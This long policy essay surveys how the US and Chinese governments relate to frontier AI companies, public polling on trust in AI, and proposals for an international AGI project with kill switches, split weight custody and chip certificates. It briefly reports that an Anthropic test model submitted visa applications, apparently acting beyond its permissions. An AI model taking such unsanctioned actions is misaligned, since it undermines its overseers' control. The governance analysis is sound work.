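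On 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei signed for Anthropic four days after the Washington court upheld the company's exclusion from Pentagon contracts. The companies promised to set up internal teams to monitor their models' capabilities, to hire outside auditors and to have an independent committee supervise the work. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that it appears to have no legal force and that Trump ruled out federal regulation, even though some executives had asked for it. Microsoft and Amazon, which own much of the computing power that AI companies rent, did not sign.

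The same day, Trump ordered agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". The order gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" to Congress, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*. Until then the old definition of AI applied, so the change gave the government no new power over the companies.

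### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The three vice chairs are Emil Michael, who runs research and engineering at the Pentagon; Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth as members too. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

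The charter of the White House's AI task force gives its members a much smaller job than a single project would, though a president planning such a project might well start with people like them. The task force adopted the charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks and control of the models. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, the study will be led by David Sacks, the former adviser who warned against a "central government AI", so it is unlikely to recommend one.

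The Force's most intrusive plan is a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and attempts to get around safeguards. The charter reportedly asks whether the law should require such warnings. After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the Force's leaders told companies in the week of the first meeting that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

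Michael is in charge of the warning system, so companies' willingness to use it is a small test of their trust in the government. When he took the job, his department was still in court defending its exclusion of Anthropic. A company might reasonably wonder whether the Pentagon will use a report of a model's misbehaviour as evidence that the company is a supply-chain risk. If companies withhold reports for that reason, the government will know less about the most dangerous systems. An office with no power over military contracts might get franker reports.

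Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, also complained that the Force had no lasting strategy authorised by Congress. Democrats will hold congressional majorities in 2027 after winning November's elections, and Engadget expects them to investigate what the AI companies have been doing.

The Justice Department created its own task force in a memo dated 13 October and announced it on 5 November. The task force coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI and took over the work of a unit the department had formed in January. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* says prosecutors may have to notify it before opening an investigation or bringing charges. This could make enforcement more consistent, but it would also give political appointees early notice of cases against companies the White House favours or dislikes. The attorney general,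 Todd Blanche, said AI development would "continue to be powered by American innovators", according to MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force*. The task force enforces existing law and does not direct the companies' research plans.

Officials and the six companies met on 3 December to set dates for carrying out the Accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies are also to announce by then how they will check that models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date.

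These dates make the Accord easier to judge, since anyone can see whether a company has named an auditor. But a company could miss every deadline without breaking the law, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor calling the Accord "nonbinding". Clayton has said that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing, but they would need to find a violation of an existing statute.

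### China's state and its competing companies

No public document describes a Chinese programme that centralises the country's frontier AI work. In its 2017 AI plan, the State Council, China's cabinet, set out to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The government then assigned self-driving cars to Baidu, city management to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and speech to iFlytek. The companies kept their own staff, owners and plans, and several later competed to build general language models despite their assigned fields.

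At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for China to develop AI through its "new whole-nation system", which means concentrating resources on a national goal. The phrase recalls the campaign that produced Chinese nuclear weapons in the 1960s. But Xi also stressed practical applications, and the State Council's "AI Plus" policy that August set targets for the use of AI rather than for superintelligence. It called for AI agents and smart devices to be in use across 70% of their potential market by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In October, the Party's proposals for the next five-year plan called for "extraordinary measures" in computer chips, machine tools, basic software and some other fields, but not in AI models. This suggests that Beijing probably sees chips as the bottleneck and thinks its companies can develop AI models without such measures.

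The Party has many ways to steer those companies. Under rules from 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its model before offering a chatbot to the public, and the chatbot's answers must reflect "core socialist values". A 2017 law obliges organisations to support state intelligence work. State-backed investors have bought 1% stakes in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba. These stakes resemble the "golden share" that some Americans propose, and ByteDance's came with a seat on the subsidiary's board. Public money matters most further down the supply chain, where a fund the state set up in 2024 has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for the chip industry.

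Chinese officials also influence decisions that a Western company would expect to make itself. News organisations reported in 2025 that officials had discouraged companies from buying certain Nvidia chips, partly to help Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, and had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to travel to the United States. These reports rely largely on anonymous sources, so their details are less certain than the published rules.

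All of this amounts to soft nationalization, and it goes further than anything in the United States, but it is not a single project. In a 2025 study of China's industrial policy for AI, Kyle Chan and colleagues at RAND describe state support at every level from chips to applications, with private companies leading the development of models. DeepSeek, the company whose models startled American investors in January 2025, grew out of a hedge fund, not a state laboratory. Its founder attended Xi's meeting with business leaders the following month. The Party apparently built closer ties with DeepSeek after the company had already succeeded against its competitors.

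China has state-backed institutes whose stated aim is general AI, including the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020. They show that the state is interested in AGI, but they work alongside the companies and have not absorbed them. A secret programme is possible, but there is reason to doubt a large one. It would need a great many advanced chips, and American export controls have made those scarce enough that Chinese companies would probably notice the loss.

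Beijing could centralize AI development quickly if it wanted to. The Party created a Central Science and Technology Commission in 2023 to direct research across ministries, and it would not have to win a lawsuit against a company that refused to cooperate. China's chip shortages also give it more reason than the United States has to pool chips. But officials would have to choose which company's methods to back, and they probably would not have chosen DeepSeek until shortly before its success in 2025.

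### What the dismissals of Chinese generals suggest

Xi chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. In October 2025 the Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, one of the commission's two vice-chairmen. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of the other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and of Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. Only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, the officer responsible for discipline, remained of the seven men who made up the commission after the 2022 Party congress.

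The official accusations mostly concern corruption and violations of discipline, and corruption in weapons procurement was certainly real. The army's newspaper also accused Zhang Youxia and Liu of undermining the system that gives the chairman ultimate responsibility for the military, which suggests that Xi doubted their obedience as well as their honesty. Zhang's father had fought alongside Xi's, and outside analysts had long considered Zhang an ally of Xi, so if Xi could not trust him, it is unclear which general he would trust.

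Xi's dismissals of his most senior generals could mean that he trusts few officers, or that he has so much control that he doesn't need to trust them. Outsiders can't easily tell which. The dismissals don't show that he fears a coup, because a ruler who can remove such generals without visible resistance may be very secure, and one who feared them might be more careful.

Because Xi distrusts his generals, he would probably choose a Party commission or a civilian loyalist over an army officer to run a single AI project, as Stalin chose Beria to run the Soviet atomic bomb project. That distrust is a weaker reason to keep the AI companies separate, since none of them answers to the army. It may also slow the military's use of AI. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear over procurement contracts might hesitate to sign new ones, though there is little direct evidence of this.

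### Why neither government has declared a single project

Ideology explains part of the American case. Trump says regulation would hold the country back in its competition with China, and *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised working with companies instead of regulating them. But the administration's objection to state control is flexible, since it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 and a golden share in US Steel. Ideology explains even less about China, where the Party has no objection to state ownership but has still left frontier AI mostly in private hands.

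Company resistance to a merger is largely untested, because no one in government is publicly known to have asked the American companies to merge. Anthropic's refusal was over two uses of its model. The companies would probably object to merging, but they have accepted the Accord, military contracts and even a new name for their product with little resistance. In China, it would be dangerous for companies to resist openly.

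Cost is a better explanation, because it applies to both countries. Private investors pay for most data centres, and competition shows the government which methods work before it has to choose. A single project would make the state pay instead and would probably drive away some researchers. In return, the state would get more control over systems it can already buy or, in China, direct.

Distrust has shaped relations between governments and companies more than it has prevented a project. Because the Pentagon and Anthropic distrusted each other, Anthropic lost a customer and the Pentagon turned to a different supplier. The closest example of distrust as a reason not to have a central AI is Sacks's fear of what a later government would do with one. But he had left his official post by the time he was chosen to lead the Force's study, and no decision-maker has said that the United States rejected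 a project because its own leaders could not be trusted with it. Officials would have little reason to admit this, so their silence is weak evidence that it wasn't the reason.

The simplest explanation is that neither leadership has yet acted as if superintelligence were close and would decide the balance of power. iDNES.cz reports that Trump does not share the fear that people could lose control of AI and insists that nobody can hold back its development. Chinese policy focuses on chips and widespread use of AI. Aschenbrenner's argument for a government project starts from the belief that a lead of a few months could win a war, and a government that does not share this belief has little reason to fund such a project. If a frightening attack changed leaders' minds, the ideology and the cost might matter much less, as they did in the first weeks of the Covid pandemic. The American government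 would then have the Defense Production Act, a favourable but contested court ruling and a committee of senior officials ready to act, but Congress would have passed no law limiting the project.

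## What surveys show about trust in governments, armed forces and companies

In autumn 2026, the American public was warier of AI than its government was. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reported that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Most people wanted slower development and binding rules. They had little trust in AI companies and not much confidence in politicians. But people who want the government to restrain AI companies do not necessarily want it to take over the companies' work.

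### Companies, the president and the parties

In the Quinnipiac poll, 3% of Americans had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% had some, 29% did not have much and 45% had none. An earlier Vox article, *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, reported in 2023 that 82% of voters did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves.

People are also suspicious when the companies ask for regulation. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), a poll of 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, 43% thought the companies proposed rules mainly to benefit themselves, for example by blocking competitors. Only 9% thought the main purpose was to protect the public. Many people would presumably see Amodei's call for federal testing of AI models the same way.

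President Trump did poorly too. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI in a poll conducted before November's elections by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. About four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI, nearly two in ten trusted both equally, and the rest were split between the two parties. Only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI. Some of the disapproval of Trump may have little to do with AI, but that can't explain why so many people trusted neither party.

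The answer options in a survey can hide this distrust. When Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters in April which party would handle AI better, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. Nearly everyone picked a party, presumably because the wording of the question encouraged it, but voters can prefer one party without trusting either.

### Fear of people and fear of AI

When Quinnipiac asked Americans which concerned them more, 52% said people using AI to harm humanity and 33% said AI agents doing harm on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, found that most people worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more people worried that someone would use it to harm others. But respondents could have been thinking of terrorists, criminals or foreign armies, so neither result shows that Americans fear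 their own leaders.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), an earlier survey of 2,000 adults, came closer to asking about power. It ran from 29 September to 5 October 2025 and was sponsored by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence. Of the respondents, 65% considered the concentration of power in whoever creates superhuman AI a good reason not to develop it. The figure was 75% among people who knew the most about what AI can do and 48% among those who knew the least.

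About as many people, 66%, thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. The survey listed six risks, and between 61% and 66% of people called each one a good reason, so many respondents may have agreed with whatever risk they read. The similar figures therefore don't show that the public considers the two dangers equally serious, and the survey does little to settle the trade-off between dictatorship and uncontrolled AI that Hadshar and Davidson left open.

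These percentages also don't measure the chance of abuse, *m*, in the earlier example of a race. If 74% of people distrust a group of leaders, that does not mean they see a 74% chance that those leaders will abuse their power.

### The government against the companies

Verasight asked about a dispute between the government and Anthropic over the safety of a model, apparently Fable 5. When asked "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?", 30% of respondents chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they did not know enough to have an opinion. On such disputes in general, 49% wanted the government to have the final say, 15% preferred the companies, and 35% were not sure.

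In the same survey, 81% supported giving the federal government authority to block an AI system if it is found to pose a risk. The wording probably explains much of the difference between this result and the 49% on the question about the final say. The question about blocking a system assumes that someone has already established the risk, and it had no "not sure" option. To support the government on the final say, people had to side with it against companies that disagree with it. The 81% supported only a veto, though a president might present the result as a mandate to control AI development.

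People tend to divide authority when given more options. CBS News found that Americans wanted companies and the government to manage AI together. In the Bryson Gillette survey, the most popular choices to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. Technology companies came fourth. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach but agreed little on who should regulate AI.

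Fox News also found that voters had little confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. This distrust of its competence should count even more strongly against a single project. A government that can't judge a company's safety tests would struggle to build a safe superintelligence, unless it hired the people who now work for the companies.

### Slowing, stopping and competing with China

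In a Quinnipiac poll about what American AI companies should do, 47% of respondents wanted them to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Another 14% wanted them to keep the current pace and 5% wanted them to speed up, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic news report on the poll. CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely.

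In the Bryson Gillette survey, however, just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved AI safe. Respondents could support several policies at once, so someone whose first choice was heavy regulation could also support a pause. Quinnipiac's question is a better guide to what people most want, while Bryson Gillette's gives a rough idea of how many would accept a pause if a government proposed one. Fewer people may accept a pause after hearing its drawbacks.

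Support for rules is broader and less sensitive to wording. Quinnipiac found that 86% wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. The White House Accord, by contrast, is voluntary. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, found that voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered, with negligible differences between the parties. The institute campaigns for AI regulation and chose the alternatives, but Quinnipiac also found broad support for mandatory standards.

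Competition with China complicates these preferences. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% put safety ahead of staying in the lead, according to El Balad, but 69% said it was important to keep competing with China. CBS News found that most people thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. These views are compatible, because someone can want the United States to stay ahead and still put safety first. But politicians could cite different answers to argue for either speeding up or slowing down.

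In the Associated Press poll, about eight in ten people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to stress competition.

Telling people about the dangers of an AI race may change their opinions a little. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 and told some of them about the risks of an AI arms race with China. This group was slightly less supportive of investing more in military AI. Neither a nationalist message nor a warning about AI's threat to humanity changed people's policy preferences. Katzke and Futerman's argument that racing is self-defeating might therefore persuade some voters, but probably not many.

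### The armed forces

Zhang and Dafoe also asked how much confidence people had in various institutions to develop and manage AI in the public's interest. University researchers ranked highest, with 50% of respondents expressing at least a fair amount of confidence in them, followed by the US military at 49%. Intelligence agencies and technology companies other than Facebook came next, then federal and state governments and the United Nations, with Facebook last.

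Americans thus had more confidence in the military than in the elected government that commands it. A president might win more support for a single project by putting a general in charge, as Roosevelt did with the atomic bomb project. But people who trust generals because they seem independent of politics could be disappointed, since the general would still take orders from the president.

Companies ranked above the government in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey but below it in Verasight's 2026 survey. The companies may have lost trust as their products became more powerful. However, the change may be smaller than it looks, because Zhang and Dafoe had people rate each institution separately, while Verasight made them choose between two in a dispute over safety.

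Newer evidence on the military is mixed. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reports on a Quinnipiac poll released in March 2026, weeks after the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic. In that poll, 69% of Americans opposed military use of AI, though nearly half of older respondents supported it. This does not show that trust in the military has fallen since 2018, because people can respect the armed forces and still dislike a particular weapon.

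Zhang and Dafoe also repeated a question from a 2017 European Union survey and found that 82% of Americans agreed that AI and robots require careful management, compared with 88% of Europeans. The question did not mention who should do the managing, so the answers don't show whether Europeans would trust their governments with a single project, let alone whether they would trust an American project.

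### Public ownership

Verasight (2026) told half of its respondents that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. The other half read about the same proposal from an unnamed senator. Support was 64% with Sanders's name and 69% without it. Each group had only about 850 people, so the five-point gap could be due to chance. Among Republicans, 48% supported the proposal even when they knew it was his.

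*69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the higher figure, but the proposal would transfer only half of the stock. The question also didn't specify who would vote the fund's shares or decide what the companies built. A citizen who wants a share of the profits may not want the president to control training runs. Like the question about blocking models, this one had no "not sure" option.

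Jacobin's *Public Ownership of Key Economic Sectors Is Popular* (2026) describes a September survey of Democratic voters in which far more respondents supported public ownership and operation of AI than opposed it. Chance Phillips, who wrote the article, commissioned the survey from the Center for Strategic Politics and wants Democrats to campaign on nationalization. The survey covers only one party's voters, but it is closer to the question of a state project than the poll on the stock proposal, because it asked about operation as well as ownership. Neither poll asked whether the government should merge the companies' work or who would command the resulting project.

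### Security officials and AI workers

The people who would run or staff a project may think differently from the public. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) surveys American national security professionals, including retired generals and former senior officials. It had 111 respondents, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They answered between late April and mid-July, and nearly half had worked for the Defense Department.

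For 61% of the security experts surveyed, the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe had already reached or passed the level they would accept to maintain American leadership. The survey defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10 million people, and 40% of respondents put the chance of one by 2050 at 5% or more. The sample is small and the Future of Life Institute supported the work, but the result suggests that a president could not count on security experts to agree that beating China justifies the risk.

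Respondents also complained that senior officials lacked technical expertise and depended on the companies for it. This could be an argument for a single project, because officials who ran one would learn far more about the technology, or against it, because many of them would start out directing work they did not understand.

In the Bryson Gillette survey, 52% of respondents who said they worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development. Heavily regulated development was the most popular policy in this group, so some of them must have supported both. These respondents were members of the public, and few are likely to have been researchers at the leading companies, so their answers are weak evidence about whether those researchers would join a government project.

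### How opinion could affect a project

Public opinion has had little visible effect on the pace of AI so far. In the 2023 poll that Vox reported, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down. In September 2026, 77% wanted to slow or stop it, while Trump was still promising not to hold the industry back. The questions were not identical, but the public's wish for caution seems to have lasted through three years of rapid progress without becoming policy.

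Elections are a weak way to express this wish if voters don't know which party would act on it. Voters also weigh other issues, and Phillips notes that Americans name the economy or the cost of living far more often than any other issue as the one that decides their vote. A president could therefore start an unpopular AI project and still win re-election if prices were falling.

People usually trust the federal government more when their own party holds the White House. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Some of that gap may reflect what each group thinks of Trump, and it might shrink or reverse under a Democratic president.

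Researchers could affect a project sooner than voters could, by refusing to join it or by leaving, although the protests of 1945 came too late to change how the government used the bomb. Surveys of the public can't show how many researchers would refuse. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits, which is more direct evidence of what AI workers think, but signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a job.

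## An international project as a check on one country's leaders

No international project to build advanced AI exists, but the appeal of one is that no single leader would control what it built. A US president can dismiss American inspectors, and a friendly Congress may decline to investigate him, but he can't dismiss a foreign government.

The most detailed design for an international project is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Forethought mainly argues that most of the benefit would come from a monopoly on developing AGI and from limits that stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. A project without close competitors could pause for a few months at dangerous moments, and the other governments would prevent any one leader from controlling the monopoly. Forethought holds this view tentatively and doesn't plan to take the research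 further.

### Why a coalition might be harder to corrupt

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains that whoever builds the first AGI decides whose instructions it ultimately obeys. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project might be able to disarm every other army and run most of the economy. It would then be a world government in practice, even if nobody had intended that. A company is the least likely to get that far, because its own government could step in. A national project has no government above it, so only foreign threats could restrain it. If one government in a coalition became authoritarian, the others could oppose it from within the coalition.

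Forethought expects member countries to demand checks because each would fear domination by the others. It also argues that few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want that than one picked at random. This second argument is weak for the project Forethought proposes. The median leader matters when votes are roughly equal, but the United States would have 52% of the votes, so its president would settle most questions whatever the other leaders thought.

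A coalition would also weaken some outside restraints. As Forethought acknowledges, it would have more military power than one country, could include the whole chip supply chain, and would face fewer potential adversaries. If its internal checks failed, fewer states could resist it.

### The alternatives

Forethought expects an international project to be more legitimate than a US-only one and to share its benefits more widely. It might also have a longer lead, because members would pool their resources. But it would be more bureaucratic, which could cause a serious mistake or let a rival catch up, and more governments would have to keep its secrets.

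The choice between an international project and regulated private companies is closer. An international monopoly brings much the same trade-offs as a merger of the American companies, including the concentration of power that worried Hadshar and Davidson most. The international project would still involve that merger and would rely on foreign governments to make it safe. Forethought itself lists concentration of power among its main hesitations.

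A project led by the United Nations would be even more legitimate and more likely to include China. Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies because the United States would be more likely to agree to it, a dispute in the Security Council could not paralyse it, and authoritarian governments would have less control. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join a coalition, the figure was 31%, which is lower but still worrying.

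### Members, votes and custody

The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. Other countries could join later. Members would need the project's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and would have to show that the resulting model could not meaningfully automate AI research. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and fund training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as those companies would otherwise attempt.

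Votes would be proportional to shares. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries that kept to the rules, and later members, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%. A simple majority would decide most matters, so the United States could decide them alone. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents this as an advantage because it gives other countries real influence over a few decisions and avoids deadlock on the rest.

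Those few decisions include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights and what values to give it. The draft treaty suggests forbidding any AI loyal to a single country or person, which addresses the hidden loyalties that worry Hadshar and Davidson. But if "deploy" means only release outside the project, American officials could use a new model internally without asking anyone.

Forethought proposes that major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The second condition matters because the United States could reach two-thirds of the votes by itself. Companies and individuals could buy shares but not vote, so their purchases would raise each government's share of the votes. If they bought 22 of the 23 points on sale, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 78 votes, exactly two-thirds. It would still need five other founders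 to agree, and any four could block it. But the plain-English draft of the treaty leaves out the second condition.

The draft also counts enforcement of the treaty as a major decision. The other voters would together have at most 48% of the vote, so they could never win a vote to enforce it against the United States.

Forethought therefore adds physical safeguards. Half the computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically possible, the project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

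Members would have to replace the treaty within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first, in the hope that AGI would help them design something better. But if superintelligence followed AGI within a year, the United States might negotiate the replacement with far more power than it had when it signed the original.

Non-members that stopped training frontier models would get cheap, restricted online access to the project's AI, part of the profits, and promises that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

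### The Intelsat precedent

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) takes its model from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. According to the paper, the United States was well ahead in the technology but chose to share it because it wanted a victory over the Soviet Union in the space race and influence in developing countries. It also feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private monopoly serving only rich countries. Congress passed the necessary law in August 1962, and the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed an interim agreement two years later. The network reached global coverage in 1969.

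Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from long-distance telephone traffic. They counted calls between the US mainland and places such as Hawaii, which increased the American share. The United States began with about 60% of the votes, and a 17% limit on the combined share of later members kept the American share above half.

For 14 kinds of important decision, the interim treaty required the votes in favour to exceed the biggest member's vote by at least 12.5 points (the treaty is reprinted in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966)). The United States therefore needed some European support on these decisions, but the other members could not pass them without the United States. If members failed to agree on certain budgets, contracts or launches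 within 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 points, so if they sided with the United States, the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it.

American dominance of Intelsat did not last. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40%, and by 1979 Intelsat had taken over management of the system from the American company COMSAT. Forethought concludes that a leading country may give up later influence in exchange for speed and early control.

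The United States agreed to that trade because everyone expected its technological lead to shrink anyway. With AGI the lead might grow, and Forethought accepts that this could make the United States less willing to give up control later. The limits also covered matters such as satellite designs and budgets, while armed forces kept their own classified systems. No president could have used Intelsat to rule the United States. Its history is good evidence that a dominant country will share a valuable commercial system on favourable terms, but it is little evidence of whether a president would share the means of staying in power.

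### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading AI companies. His closest model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs of an American-led project and get access according to what they contribute. The programme is also notorious for delays and overspending. The partnership would start with a pilot project and grow if that succeeded. It might eventually get most or all of the newest chips, which would draw in the private companies without a ban on their work.

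Belfield ranks this partnership against private and purely national projects on seven qualities. He puts it first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, peacefulness and resistance to misuse. It comes second to a national project on security and last on feasibility. He ranks the national project worst for misuse, because it would concentrate power that a government could use to undermine democracy. These rankings are his own judgments, which he says are meant to contribute to the debate rather than settle it.

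Belfield's plan gives allies less formal power than Forethought's. He expects them to be "notified or consulted" while the United States decides, because voting could cause deadlock or leave it outvoted. The data centres would be on American soil, guarded by American agencies. The allies' protection would be their ability to leave and take their money, researchers and chip-making equipment with them. They could also threaten to build a rival project, though Belfield doubts that East Asian countries that depend on American troops could carry out the threat.

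### Spreading influence through ownership

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, wants to avoid government ownership. One or more companies would develop AGI under American regulation, and people and governments worldwide could buy their shares. A single country might be limited to 20% of the shares, and some shares could carry more votes than others. The US government would promise not to nationalize the companies or force foreign shareholders to sell. Bostrom thinks the present system is already roughly like this, so his proposal is partly an argument against nationalization.

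He argues that wide ownership would be fairer than it sounds. A US project would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. Even if all Americans had an equal say, he puts a national project at 0.96 on the Gini scale, where 0 means equal shares and 1 means one person has everything. World share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. The difference is small, and both figures describe extreme inequality. One reader in the LessWrong discussion *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* thought the model could work only if new shares heavily diluted early owners' votes.

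The more important claim for trust in leaders is that the company and the government could each stop the other. A president who wanted to seize the company would also anger rich and powerful shareholders, including members of his own country's elite. Bostrom compares this to how multinational companies bring in prominent local families as investors in countries where property rights are insecure.

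However, shareholders might protect their property without protecting anyone's freedom. An investor who kept receiving dividends could tolerate a president who used the company's AI to spy on journalists. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also showed that a government can heavily pressure a company without taking any shares. Bostrom himself expects fast progress to require unusually close contact between the company and the government, possibly amounting to soft nationalization.

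### If the host government seized the data centres

Under Belfield's plan, the allies could withdraw if a president sent soldiers to take over the project's data centres in the United States. Withdrawal would hurt a project that still needed them, but it might come too late if the project had already built AGI. Britain had little leverage when Congress ended atomic cooperation in 1946, because the bomb already existed.

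Forethought's kill switches would let the allies act at once, but if a data centre stops only when it receives a signal, soldiers can keep it running by cutting the cable. Bostrom describes a better arrangement, in which the machines keep working only as long as enough countries regularly send coded messages, so cutting the cable would shut them down. Belfield describes a similar control built into the chips, which would slow down or stop without a regularly renewed certificate. He expects such features to take time to develop.

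Members would also have to decide how many countries it should take to stop the machines. If six of nine keyholders had to keep sending messages for the machines to run, any four could stop the project by withholding theirs. If only four had to send messages, stopping it would take six countries acting together, and some would hesitate to defy the country that defends them. The first rule protects better against a president, but a foreign enemy could then halt the project by hacking or threatening four governments.

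Splitting the weights could protect a stored model but not, by itself, one in use. Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to divide a key so that any six of nine holders can rebuild it while five learn nothing. But the chips need the weights to run the model, so once the founders had unlocked it for daily use, a working copy would be in the American data centres. Protecting that copy would require secure hardware that could withstand a government with physical possession of the chips and power over the American companies that designed them.

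Even if the weights stayed locked, American engineers would know how they had built the model. In a hypothetical case where training had taken four months on all the project's chips, repeating it on the American half might take about eight. The allies could refuse to supply new chip-making machines, but the existing chips would keep working. Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, would not be a founder, because Forethought wants to make it easier for China to join.

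Shared custody would therefore mostly delay a president. A delay of several months could still be valuable if Congress, the courts and the army were willing to use it, but much less so if they had already given in.

### Whether a distrusted leader would accept limits

The leaders whom these limits would restrain most have the least reason to accept them. In the earlier model of a race, a leader who does not count his own abuse of power as a loss places a high value on winning alone, so he would see a foreign kill switch as a threat. A leader who meant to obey the law would lose less by signing, but his citizens would also need the protection less.

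Forethought gives reasons why even a selfish government might join an international project. Allies would share the cost, provide researchers and guarantee supplies of chips. They could also threaten to withhold those supplies, close their markets or sell to China instead. Forethought adds that these threats might not need to be very credible, since the United States would still control the vast majority of what happened. But if a president is willing to join because he keeps nearly all the control, the project's limits on him will be weak.

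A better opportunity might come from a president who shared David Sacks's fear of later governments. Especially near the end of his term, he could accept limits that would mainly bind the next president. A Congress that distrusted the president could also refuse to fund the project unless he signed.

A successor might then take the country out of the project. The 1964 Intelsat treaty let any member withdraw with three months' notice, and George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a vote in Congress. The kill switches would have to keep working after withdrawal, and a president planning to withdraw would try to prevent that.

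### What foreign witnesses could add

Partial checks can still make abuse harder. A joint project would have to tell its members when a training run was due, how long it would last, and how much computing power and what data it would use. Belfield expects this sharing of information, and public debate in several countries, to make a secret plan much harder to carry out. A president could lock out a Japanese or German inspector, but that would show everyone that he had something to hide.

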